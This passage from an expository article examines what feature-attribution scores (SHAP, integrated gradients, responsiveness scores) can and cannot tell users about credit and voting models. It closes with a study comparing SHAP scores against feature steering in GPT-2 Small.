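| Above 0 but below $1/m$ | Doesn't change the label alone, but can in combination |
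| From $1/m$ to $1 - 1/m$ | May or may not change the label alone |
| 1 | Changes the label alone |

When all six countries vote yes, $1/m$ is 10/60. The Netherlands scores 9/60, which is below $1/m$, so the motion still passes if only the Netherlands withdraws its yes vote. Germany's 14/60 falls in the third row, where both outcomes are possible. Even a very high score may not settle whether the motion would fail without that voter. In a rule with weights 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and cutoff 5, the first voter scores 5/6 when everyone votes yes, but the other five can pass the motion without it.

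Averaging over random votes instead of using an all-no baseline lowers the score that rules out a decisive vote only slightly, from 0.167 to 0.164. The Netherlands scores 0.122, so the conclusion still holds.

The same reasoning applies, with the signs reversed, to a refused applicant if the baseline is someone the bank would approve. Suppose the two differ in five features and the applicant's income scores −0.1. Raising income alone to the baseline level can't get the applicant approved, because if it could, the score would be −0.2 or lower. Any smaller raise must fail too, because the model is increasing. The applicant can therefore use the score to avoid a useless effort, but a score of −0.3 wouldn't guarantee that raising income alone would be enough.

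Integrated gradients don't support these inferences. In the earlier bank example, income got no credit, yet resetting it would have turned an acceptance into a rejection. Luxembourg got a share of 1/17, even though its vote could never change the outcome.

### Other restrictions and other scores

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the models that would give the observed output for a case and keep those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

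By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slope and curvature are known to be small. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. For trees, a gradient of zero rules out only those with a split exactly at the input. The gradient can still accurately predict the effect of a small enough change, but how small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient.

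If a bank truthfully tells an applicant that an income of 40,000 euros would have been enough, the applicant has learned what they wanted to know, even though the set of possible models may be as complex as before. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that users can deduce nothing tangible from current explanations of complex models, since their definition concerns the model as a whole. Their proposed remedy is more persuasive. A developer could state how far around the applicant's case an explanation remains valid, or disclose a limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

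### Asking the model directly

If we can run the model, we can often answer the question without any score. To find out what Germany's departure would do, we can change its vote and run the rule again. In an increasing model with continuous features, one run at the highest income the applicant could reach shows whether any raise would be enough. If so, we can find the smallest sufficient raise by repeatedly halving the range of possible raises. Eight more runs narrow a range of 20,000 euros to less than 100.

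Models that aren't increasing need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether raising ten features by up to 5% each could raise the output by at least 1%. They assume the output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature, so if the output is 1% higher at one point, it is also higher at every point less than 1% away. By their calculation, roughly 20,000 random runs would detect such an increase over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

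This calculation assumes that the range tested contains the whole region of raised output. If the output peaks only when all ten features rise by the full 5%, only 1/1,024 of that region is inside the range, and random sampling would need about 22 million runs. An evenly spaced grid with three values of each feature guarantees detection even in this case, and takes $3^{10}$ = 59,049 runs for ten features or three runs for one.

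The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the runs can avoid this in the worst case. But if the model is increasing, one run with all ten features at the top of the range is enough. The hardest case is a steep threshold in a model that isn't increasing, because the label can change and change back between two grid points.

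Cheon and colleagues use direct queries to calculate a responsiveness score, which is the probability that a random permitted change to one feature produces the desired label. In their small example, a lender refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. Having two loans or none would lead to approval, but having one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. For continuous features, Cheon and colleagues sampled 500 permitted changes. If none leads to approval, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of all permitted changes would.

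They used these scores to check the lists of reasons that lenders send out, which name up to four features each. For a logistic regression trained on home-equity credit data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could get the applicant approved if it alone changed.

Much of this failure would have happened with any scores. Only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have reversed the decision by changing a single feature. Another 36.8% needed to change two or more features together, and the remaining 22.2% could not have reversed it. SHAP therefore identified a feature that would work for about 55% of the applicants who needed to change only one, and LIME did so for about 18%. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised SHAP's share to about 72%.

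Knowing which feature to change may still not be enough. In a tree ensemble trained on other credit data, an applicant using 99% of their available credit would be approved at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would lead to approval was a decrease of at least 581. A useful explanation would have to give the direction and size of the change. A bank might also want to fix a model that would approve someone only if they earned less.

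The bank may also retrain its model before the applicant can act. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can rely on different collinear features, as in the earlier pair of trees, where one used only Germany's vote and the other only Italy's. To stay faithful, a ranking has to change when one such model replaces the other.

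### Steering a language model

Researchers can also change features inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares SHAP scores with the effects of such changes in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

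The researchers trained two classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. The researchers computed SHAP scores for the probes' outputs, then steered the language model by artificially raising one feature's activity while the model ran. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations across 116 features.

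| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

After correction for the number of tests, both SHAP correlations with the size of the effect were statistically significant, but neither correlation with its direction was.

The scores were almost certain to fail at predicting the direction of change, because each feature's score was a signed average over 2,000 reviews, computed against a background of 100 other reviews from the same collection. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every Shapley score, so when both come from the same data, positive and negative scores cancel on average, whatever the model. The sign of what remains mostly reflects chance differences between the two samples.

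Scores for individual reviews avoid this cancellation. Among the features active in a review, they matched the direction of the effect better than the averages did. The mean rank correlations were only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, though. In this test the researchers switched features off instead of raising them.

They also edited sentences to change the sentiment in a known way. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP scores were fairly good at picking out the features whose activity had changed (0.792, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the result was 0.520. The scores described activity only at the end of the sentence, which may explain the difference, since an added clause changes the ending and a deletion often doesn't.

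The study's main limitation is that SHAP explained the probes while steering tested the language model. A probe can rely on features that the language model doesn't use to choose its next word, so a low correlation doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. For the linear probe, we can calculate the effect of raising a feature by multiplying the feature's weight by the increase. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one task. In a repeat of the steering analysis on ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction.
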